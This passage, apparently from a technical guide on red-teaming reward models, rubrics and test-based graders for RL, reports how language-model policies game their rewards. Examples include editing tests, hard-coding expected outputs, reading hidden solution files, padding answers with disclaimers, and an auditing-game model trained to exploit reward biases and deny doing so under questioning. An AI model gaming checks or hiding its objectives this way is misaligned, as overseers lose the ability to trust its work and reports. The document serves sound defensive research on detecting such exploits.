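| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| PPO, reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

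The researchers attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share, because shared biases produce no disagreement to detect. This is plausible, but the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. All three problems were known in advance, so the table doesn't show how well the Auditor would handle a new one. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's internals.

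Exploits also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests gave in to users 58.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the starting policy. An attack on one term can therefore change behaviour that another term is supposed to control, so the developer should score the attacker's responses on every term.

### Measuring exploitation one bias at a time

An overall attack rate can't show which of a reward model's biases a policy has learned to use. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the use of each bias separately in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They were rebuilding a test model from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. The model deliberately exploits reward model biases and hides that it does so, and other researchers can use it to test methods for uncovering hidden goals.

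The biases came from the earlier study, which described 52 of them in synthetic documents. For example, reward models supposedly rate recipes more highly if they include chocolate and penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the later training to see whether the model would exploit biases it had read about but never practised exploiting. They measured those five and five of the 46 biases used in training.

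For each bias, Claude wrote 100 prompts that gave an obvious opportunity to exploit it, preferably where doing so would be inappropriate. One prompt for the chocolate bias, for example, was a request for a Caesar salad dressing. A language model judge then decided whether each response exploited the bias.

The model, Llama 3.3 70B, went through three stages of training:

- In the first, it learned to predict the synthetic documents, which gave it knowledge of the biases.
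- In the second, it trained with DPO on pairs of responses, with the preferred ones exploiting more biases. Exploitation rose for both the practised and the unpractised biases.
- In the third, it trained to resist questions about its objective. Exploitation stayed about the same, while the rate at which it admitted to the objective under questioning fell to nearly zero.

Fine-tuning only on the high-reward responses, instead of using DPO, raised exploitation of the biases practised in training but lowered exploitation of the unpractised ones. A test limited to the practised biases would have missed this difference. The third stage also shows why a developer should measure exploitation from the model's responses to ordinary requests rather than by asking the model about its motives.

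These rates describe a policy, not a real reward model. During training, the reward was a language model classifier's count of the biases the policy exploited, so the reward had those biases by construction. The same test could be used on real terms. A developer could take the biases that controlled edits have revealed, write 100 prompts for each, and measure how often the policy exploits them before and after optimising the term. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a rate can be as high as 5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two biases may be due to chance.

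### Turning attacks into numbers for each term

To compare learned terms, the developer needs to use the same definition of a successful attack for all of them. For example, an attack might count as successful if the term scores the response above 90% of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, while the response's gold score is at least one standard deviation below the starting policy's average. Using percentiles makes the first condition comparable between terms with different scales. The second condition excludes responses that are odd but harmless.

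Three numbers then describe each term:

- The success rate at a fixed budget is the share of prompts on which the attacker succeeds at least once within B attempts.
- The cost of the first success is the median number of attempts needed, plus the computing time spent on training the attacker.
- The gold score lost per success is the starting policy's average gold score minus that of the successful attacks.

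The following hypothetical example has three learned terms and 16 attempts per prompt. The last column is the success rate times the loss per success, with losses measured in standard deviations.

| Term | Success rate | Median attempts to first success | Gold score lost per success | Gold score lost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 40% | More than 16 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Politeness | 90% | 5 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
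| Safety | 10% | More than 16 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

Helpfulness and politeness lose almost the same gold score per prompt, but the politeness exploits are mild and easy to find, while the helpfulness exploits are rarer and do more damage. A policy would probably discover the politeness exploits early in training. When most prompts yield no success, as with helpfulness and safety, the median is unknown. The developer should report it as above the budget instead of averaging only the successes.

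Training an attacker can take more compute than running its attempts. Adv-RM's attacker took about 12 hours to train on 16 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, the same as an ordinary policy training run in that study. Two rounds of attack and repair tripled total training compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Controlled edits take far less compute, so it makes sense to run them on every learned term and reserve trained attackers for terms that will have a large weight.

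Published results rarely include all three numbers. The human judges of Adv-RM's attacks only chose the better response in each pair, which gives a success rate but not the size of the loss. In an experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success, which required the gold score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker still succeeded on all 128 test prompts.

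### What successes and failures show

A successful attack proves that the reward model has a weakness, but not that ordinary training will find it. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy on the same reward model for three times as long as was useful. Under the strict definition, only 1.3% of its responses counted as successful attacks, compared with 100% for the attacker. Most of them were decent answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacker is rewarded for writing bad responses, while ordinary training doesn't favour a bad response over a good one with the same score. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for prompts on which the policy produces something harmful and the reward model fails to penalise it.

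A failed attack is even weaker evidence. If an attacker fails on all 128 prompts, its true success rate on similar prompts is probably below 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the same attacker with the same budget. Two older methods, which replace words with synonyms or change the style of the text, scored 0% under the strict definition against the same reward model that Adv-RM's attacker beat every time. A developer who had tried only those methods would have wrongly concluded that the term was robust.

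An attack's failure after a repair has the same limitation. Adv-RM's own attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but when Beigi and colleagues used Adv-RM, the policy still gave in to users more often than it had before training. A repaired term therefore needs to be tested with a different kind of attacker.

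## Red-teaming rubrics and test-based graders before training

Developers can red-team rubrics and test-based graders, which means attacking their own system to find its faults, before any training. This takes fairly little effort because anyone can read a rubric or a test program and look for gaps between what it checks and what its author wanted. Attackers have to probe a learned reward model from outside, because nobody can read its preferences off its weights.

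### Attacking and repairing a rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for rubrics that a language model writes separately for each prompt. A second model, the verifier, marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the share passed. The method, RubricArmor, alternates between attacking the rubric and repairing it.

In the attack step, an attacker model writes a complete response to the prompt and describes what is wrong with it. The attack succeeds if:

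s(x, y; R) = 1 and q = 1

Here s is the reward for response y to prompt x under rubric R, so the first condition is that the response passes every criterion. The value of q is 1 if a separate judge confirms that the alleged defect exists and substantially harms the response. This judge receives the prompt, the response and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the score, so a full score can't affect its verdict.

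In one of the paper's examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response earns full reward. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct definition contains, so a wrong definition passes.

After a successful attack, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would detect the defect. In the Paris case it adds the missing factual check, and in the other it spells out the definition. RubricArmor keeps the change only if the same response now scores below 1 and a reviewing model approves. The reviewer checks that the new criteria detect this defect, that the valid older requirements remain, and that other correct answers can still pass. The next attack targets the revised rubric.

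The loop stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. Stopping early doesn't prove that the rubric is sound, because a round can end without a change when the attacker finds nothing or when the repair model can't fix what the attacker found. A developer should record which happened.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged 77.09% accuracy. The next-best method, the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, averaged 73.97%, and rubrics written in one step averaged 70.11%. The number of criteria per rubric barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

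They then trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts and compared the results for each on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Its leads over the next-best method were only 0.1 to 1.6 points, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The two exceptions were win rates that weren't corrected for length or style, and RubricArmor led on the corrected versions.

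Removing the adversarial objective lowered accuracy to 72.80%. The attacker still wrote a response that met the rubric, but didn't try to make it bad. The researchers also skipped the quality judge in this version, so the change in objective may not explain the whole drop. In another version, the attacker described possible defects but wrote no response. Accuracy was lower still, at 71.69%, and on two of the nine sets these rubrics did worse than the ones written in one step. Imagined defects may lead to criteria that penalise good answers.

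The attacker, the quality judge and the repair model all used the same model, and the verifier used a different one. The attacker and the judge will both miss a defect that the shared model doesn't recognise, and a defect that it wrongly confirms can enter the rubric as a new requirement. A developer who copies the method would do better to use a quality judge from another model family.

### Attacking one criterion at a time

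To decide which criterion deserves less weight, a developer needs the attack success rate for each criterion, not just for the whole rubric. The following test adapts RubricArmor to single criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not run it, so no published results show how well it works.

1. For criterion i, write a sentence that states its purpose, separate from its wording.
2. Give an attacker the prompt, the criterion and the purpose, and ask for a response that passes the criterion but fails the purpose.
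3. Have the training grader mark criterion i.
4. Have an independent judge decide whether the response serves the purpose. The judge sees the prompt, the response and the purpose, but not the criterion's wording or the grader's mark.
5. Allow up to B attempts on each of N prompts.

An attempt succeeds if the grader marks the criterion as met but the judge finds that the response fails the criterion's purpose. As with learned reward models, the criterion's attack rate is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds.

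Shan and Shao describe a medical criterion that suits this test, which is whether the response advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. It is meant to get people professional advice before they do something risky. An attacker can write a response that recommends a dangerous dose and adds a standard sentence about consulting a doctor. That response meets the criterion, but few readers would think it served the purpose.

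Criteria that require a response to contain something are natural targets, because a policy can satisfy them by adding a sentence without improving the rest of the response. In the medical rubrics that Shan and Shao discuss, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight.

The attack on criterion i doesn't have to pass the other criteria, but the developer should record how many it fails, because a policy is unlikely to learn an exploit that gains credit on one criterion but loses it on three others.

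Prompts often have their own rubrics, so many criteria apply to only one prompt, and a failure rate for a single prompt means little. The developer can instead pool criteria that require the same kind of thing, such as stating a fact, giving a warning or citing a study. With 40 criteria in a group, the standard error of the failure rate is at most 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a group that fails half the time from one that rarely fails.

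### Loose wording, missing criteria and judge errors

Attacks succeed for different reasons, and each reason needs a different fix. A person can find the reason by reading the response and answering three questions.

| Does it meet the criterion as written? | Does it serve the criterion's purpose? | Is the whole answer good? | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Any answer | The grader made an error | Use a better grader, or check the same point with a program |
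| Yes | No | Any answer | The wording is loose | Rewrite the criterion |
| Yes | Yes | No | A criterion is missing | Add one |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The reference judge made an error | Discard the case and correct the judge |

Only grader errors and loose wording count against the criterion itself. In the Paris example, the criterion about the capital works correctly, and lowering its weight would not add the missing check. The convergence example is one of loose wording.

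*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) sorts rubric failures into finer categories. In some cases, the criterion is wrong or out of date, or accepts only one of several defensible answers. These faulty answer keys made up 9% to 32% of cases, depending on the breakdown. In others, the criterion asks for named studies or sample sizes, and the judge can check only that a citation looks right, not that the study exists. Giving the judge a way to look up citations might help with this problem, but clearer wording won't.

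Loose wording can also lower the score of a good response. In one case from the same work, two interchangeable medical notes scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used the criterion's term for a body structure and the other used an accepted synonym. Attackers look only for undeserved credit, so the developer has to test for this separately by rewording good responses and checking that their scores don't change.

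The last row of the table matters because the measured rate depends on the reference judge. In a tax question from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, the reference comparison preferred an answer with a wrong threshold copied from a web page over the supposed exploit, whose calculations were correct.

Attacking a rubric's criteria one at a time can't reveal criteria that are missing. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) tests for these gaps on 400 prompts by asking GPT-4o for answers that satisfy a rubric but are poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover. GPT-4o then rates the answers from 0 to 10. High ratings suggest that the rubric leaves few gaps, because even deliberately poor answers had to be fairly good to satisfy it. However, GPT-4o both writes and rates the answers, so faults it doesn't notice would not lower the ratings.

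### Checking graders that run tests

A test program gives the same result every time, so once a policy finds a wrong output that passes, it can earn the reward again by repeating that output. The simplest check is to confirm that a known correct solution passes and that a run that does nothing fails. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) required both results for each of the 20 tasks in *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair broken online services. They also had adversarial agents try to cheat, and they cite evidence that published tests are often weaker than they look. In SWE-Marathon, another coding benchmark, agents bypassed the verifier in 10.2% of runs.

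These two runs don't cover outputs that are nearly right. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software assistants, tests some of these cases by altering correct sequences of actions. The verifier should still accept the result if the alteration is harmless, and reject it if the alteration makes the result wrong.

Testing a grader on slightly altered correct answers won't reveal every weakness. When the Gaia2 researchers used an early version of their verifier in RL, the policy learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the verifier's language model judge to accept wrong answers. Slightly altering a correct answer wouldn't produce such code. The researchers solved the problem by adding a general check on style.

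In fuzzing, software generates large numbers of unusual outputs and runs the grader on all of them. Since people can't label so many, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends comparing a permissive version of the grader with a stricter one and inspecting the cases where they disagree. It tested graders for mathematics, code and tool calls this way. It also recommends reporting how many outputs each grader accepts alongside its false positives, since a grader that rejects everything has no false positives but is useless.

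### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

When the policy is an agent that can run commands and edit files, it can exploit more than the test program. It may find answers in a nearby file or change how the program measures success. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often models do this when an honest solution is available.

The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. Each family has six steps. Thaman copied a common arrangement in which grading scripts and helper files sit near the task files, rather than planting weaknesses. The instructions didn't mention monitoring.

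Each run gets two results, one for correctness and one for exploits. A program the agent cannot access recalculates the correct output, and a fixed set of rules flags exploits in the log, such as inventing an intermediate result to skip a step. A run can therefore produce the correct output and still count as an exploit.

Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The differences did not show up in success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks with no exploits, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%.

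All 13 models faced the same graders, so an exploit rate depends on the model as well as the grader. A developer who tests a grader with a model that seldom cheats may miss the grader's flaws. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1-Zero but had less RL, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a low exploit rate in the starting policy is weak evidence that the rate will stay low after training.

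Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and the exploit rate rose for every model. It went from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. A test on easy tasks will therefore make a grader look safer than it is on harder training tasks.

In another set of runs, agents had to complete up to seven tasks in sequence, each using the output of the last. Exploit rates were low for one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't check their own work. If so, the jump comes as much from the hidden check as from the length of the chain. Each model had only five runs at each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

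For someone choosing a grader, the most useful experiment is Thaman's, which changed the environment while keeping the models and tasks the same. Thaman randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step, enforced strict output formats, protected the files that affect grading and limited what the agent could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Protecting the grading process and its formats was the most effective single measure, followed by limiting file access. The 13 models' separate exploit rates average 4.6%, not 6.5%, so the before-and-after figures presumably come from a different mix of runs, and the size of the drop is more informative than the 6.5% starting rate.

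All of these rates are somewhat uncertain because the rules that detect exploits can make mistakes. A manual check found three false alarms in 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. But finding none in 50 is compatible with missed exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs, which is about the overall exploit rate before hardening.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

One way to avoid missing exploits is to use tasks that models cannot pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. The instructions told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass was an exploit.

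An alteration meant to make a task impossible might leave it solvable. To catch this in the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, the researchers ran the original correct fix and an empty one on each altered task, and kept the task only if both failed. This check removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with conflicting tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed value. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected values.

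Seemingly minor changes in conditions had large effects on cheating rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with instructions to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, letting models formally request human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also reduced honest success on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored honest success, though models could still tailor their code to the specific test cases.

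A developer can alter the tests for a sample of training tasks so that no honest response earns any reward, then run the starting policy on them. Any pass reveals a way to earn the reward dishonestly. The policy will cheat more often on these impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, but the rate is still relevant to training because the policy faces the same situation on hard prompts where every honest attempt fails.

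*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to rubrics. Each of its 169 tasks asks a question that the supplied documents can't answer, and a certificate lists what an honest answer must and must not claim. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contain no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. An attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

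They count a rubric as exploited if an attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as a fixed honest answer. On 150 tasks, attacks exploited 8% of the rubrics from the best of 11 models and 26% from the worst. Rates also varied widely by task; for three Claude models, the rate was 52–60% when the evidence was insufficient and 0% when the question rested on a false premise.

More specific criteria didn't always help. The researchers tested rubrics on 45 hard tasks on which earlier rubrics had failed, so exploit rates were higher than usual. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging had an exploit rate of 64%, and rubrics from seven of the 11 models had higher rates. Qin and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as "state the threshold" helps the attacker by requiring exactly the claim that the evidence can't support. Rubrics based directly on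 the certificates had no exploits in 45 tasks, although the researchers also used the certificates to decide what counted as an exploit.

The researchers also tried 18 of the hard tasks without an attacker. A policy without access to the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers used the rubric to select the best. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the selected answer was always honest. A rubric that fails against a determined attacker may therefore work well under light optimisation, but best-of-5 is a far weaker form of optimisation than RL.

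Planting a known weakness is another way to detect exploits with certainty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds files that an honest agent has no reason to open, such as a hidden solution, and records any access automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to command-line tasks. These tests measure how readily a policy takes an available shortcut, but they can't show whether the developer's own grader has one.

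### What a comparable exploit rate must state

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, records attack results together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and avoids comparing numbers from protocols that measured different things. An attack success rate for a reward term needs to be reported with the same four facts.

An exploit rate can be a percentage of attempts, steps, tasks or whole chains, and this choice is the unit of analysis. If an exploit succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once on 56% of prompts with 16 attempts each. The unit also affects how certain a rate looks. The Reward Hacking Benchmark gives an upper limit of 1.3% for its two models with no exploits, which matches about 275 observations, the number of separate steps (240) plus the number of chains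 (35). If each of the 40 six-step runs counted as one observation, the upper limit would be 8.8%. Steps from the same run may well succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty probably lies between the two.

An attacker's access to the grader means what it can see and change. RubricArmor's attacker reads every criterion, whereas a policy in RL usually sees only the prompt and learns about the rubric through its scores. An attack rate measured with full access therefore shows what a policy might eventually find, not what it will find early in training. For test programs, the report should say whether the attacker could read the tests, edit them, and resubmit after a failure. Allowing several submissions raised the average rate from 33% to 38% in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

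Red-teaming should repeat every step that varies by chance. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, attacks succeeded against some rubrics and failed against others. With only one rubric per task, the results on those 27 would have depended partly on luck. The attacker and the grader also vary, so repeating the whole test with the same rubric can change the verdict.

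The choice of judge can affect the measured exploit rate more than the choice of attacker. Qin and colleagues kept 45 attacks and their rubrics and scores fixed, and changed only the model that decided whether each answer violated the certificate. The exploit rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 33% when all three judges had to find a violation, 62% when a majority had to, and 80% when one was enough. Replacing the attacker had changed the total by only one case. No human labels settled which judge was right, so the true rate is unknown.

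A developer who uses one judging model for the safety criteria and another for the style criteria could therefore see a twofold difference that has nothing to do with the criteria. The developer should use the same judge, number of attempts and level of access for every term, and have a person check a sample of the verdicts for each. A complete result for one criterion might read: "The attacker saw the criterion and had four attempts per prompt. It received undeserved credit on 23 of 100 prompts (95% interval 15–32%), and a person who hadn't seen the grader's marks confirmed each case."

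## Measuring false credit criterion by criterion in a pilot training run

A pilot run finds the undeserved credit that a policy picks up by itself while training on the full reward, whereas red-teaming finds the credit that an attacker can obtain on purpose. The developer trains for a limited number of steps, saves a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, and has each checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts. The training grader and a stronger reference both mark every answer on every criterion. One run covers all the criteria, while optimising each criterion alone could take dozens of runs.

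### The runs and the panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, developed this measurement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric of weighted criteria, and the rubrics in a sample of 500 prompts averaged about 26 criteria. The reward was the weight of the credited criteria divided by the weight of all the criteria.

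For each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical training settings. The reference was a panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of which contributed to the reward. Every 25 steps, the training grader and the panel marked the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. A run of 475 steps has 19 checkpoints, so the panel makes about 17,000 calls if each member marks a whole rubric in one call. These full training runs took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs, but a developer can make the same measurement on a shorter run.

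### The exploitation rate

The measurement uses three indicators for each criterion at each checkpoint, all of which are either 0 or 1:

- S is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion.
- N is 1 if S is 1 now but was 0 at the previous checkpoint, so the criterion is newly credited.
- J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion.

With w as the criterion's weight, and the sums running over every criterion of every test prompt, the exploitation rate is:

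exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The following made-up example has five criteria for the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel members who accept it | N | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of possible kidney damage | 10 | No | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the effects on both the kidneys and blood pressure | 8 | No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
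| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests another painkiller and its daily limit | 4 | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 22. The panel unanimously rejects one of them, which has a weight of 8, so the exploitation rate is 8/22, or 36%. The rate excludes the false credit for plain language because the policy already had it at the previous checkpoint, and counting it would let the starting policy's habits affect the result. The painkiller criterion doesn't count as false credit because one panel member accepts it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 12/22, or 55%.

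Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, which is true only if the panel is right when it is unanimous. To check, they compared the graders with about 3,200 pass or fail labels from experts in each subject, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The unanimous panel scored 80.5 on medicine and 80.3 on science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, almost the same as the panel. Some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong grader's runs may therefore have been deserved.

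Chance also affects the rate. With one answer per prompt, a criterion can become newly credited because the policy happened to write a different answer, even if it learned nothing. A developer can estimate this effect by sampling two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and computing the rate between them. Only a difference from this baseline can be due to training.

### What happened during training

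Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the credit the policy was gaining was false. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The policy improved under the weak grader for a while. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, so it gave no reason to stop training. Scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 at step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

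Larger policies exploited the weak grader no less often. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both reached higher panel scores than the smaller policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

The graders already differed widely at the first measurement, so a very short pilot would have been enough to choose between them, though not to show how far the rate would climb. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences, such as a few points between the two subjects under the strong grader, could be due to chance.

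### Why agreement hides false credit

Before training, the researchers compared candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on the starting policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject. The table shows five of the graders on the medical prompts. False positives are criteria that the grader credits and the panel rejects, and false negatives are the reverse. The table gives both as shares of all judgements. The last column is an estimate that assumes 30% of criteria deserve credit, close to the share the panel credited in the starting policy's answers.

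| Grader | Agreement | False positives | False negatives | Estimated share of credits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 56% |

Nearly a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gives are false, and on the science prompts 44% are, even though it agrees with the panel on 83% of judgements. Most criteria are unmet at the start, so a grader gets much of its agreement from rejecting them correctly. Ranking graders by agreement can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B but gives 1.5 times as many false credits.

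False negatives also do harm, because they leave good answers unrewarded. If errors were random, as in the model that Gupta and Joshi use, false positives and false negatives would weaken the learning signal equally. But a policy can learn to repeat an answer that wrongly earns credit, whereas a false negative gives it nothing to repeat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public programming benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

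*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the effects of false positives and false negatives by training a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately damaged graders. An exact grader scored the same responses to measure how far the reward differed from the correct score. As a grader's error in choosing between answers increased, this gap grew 2.3 times as steeply for graders that were too generous as for graders that were too strict. The comparison used only four graders, but it supports considering false positives first when choosing a grader.

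### How graders came to give false credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training grader and the panel, then wrote a sentence on why the grader had been wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three main types, each with two subtypes.

| Type | What the grader did | Share of false credits |
|---|---|---|
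| Partial credit for a compound criterion | Accepted one of two required elements | 32.9% |
| | Accepted fewer items than the criterion required | 3.1% |
| Implied content treated as stated | Inferred a claim that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| | Accepted a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |
| Imprecise matching | Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| | Accepted an answer on the right topic without the required claim | 21.1% |

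The most common mistake in the table is crediting a criterion that the answer only partly meets, such as crediting the second criterion in the ibuprofen example when the answer discusses only the kidneys. The grading instructions already told every grader to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of its parts, so repeating the instruction probably wouldn't help. Splitting the criterion into two is more promising because the grader would then check one thing at a time.

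The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. An early checkpoint should therefore be enough to identify which kinds of criteria need rewriting, even if it greatly understates the amount of false credit. The classification depends on GPT-5.4, which was also a panel member, so a person should read some of the cases before anyone rewrites a rubric.

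### Deserved credit for worse answers

The exploitation rate can't detect that a policy's answers are getting worse if they still meet the criteria they get credit for. This happened in the medical run with the strong grader, where the panel mostly preferred the trained policy when judging by the rubric but the starting policy when judging without one. In the comparison without the rubric, the panel members also rated particular qualities of the answers from 1 to 7.

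| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for this comparison may have exaggerated the decline. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they directly penalize what the policy had learned from the rubric. A developer who runs this comparison should also try neutral instructions.

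Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors and other faults, had only 8.6%, and the remainder fitted neither group. The table shows how much of each type the policy satisfied before and after training, according to the panel.

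| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Presence: lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Presence: states a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence: contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
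| Absence: avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers rose the most. When each type's gain is multiplied by its weight, they account for about a fifth of the total improvement in rubric score, with less than a tenth of the weight. The panel agreed that the disclaimers were there, so this credit was not false, but only a whole-answer reference can show whether they made the answers better.

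Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers compared checkpoints on the same prompt, longer answers tended to satisfy more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they satisfied. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria also contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims didn't change, so the additional errors apparently came from the larger number of claims.

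Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish a cause. They did not run the direct test, which would be to train a policy on rubrics with more weight on faults. HealthBench offers some indirect support. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. On its prompts, the trained policy won with the rubric but lost without it in 33% of clear verdicts, compared with 70% on the researchers' own prompts. The two sets of prompts differ in other ways too.

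### A stopping signal that needs no panel

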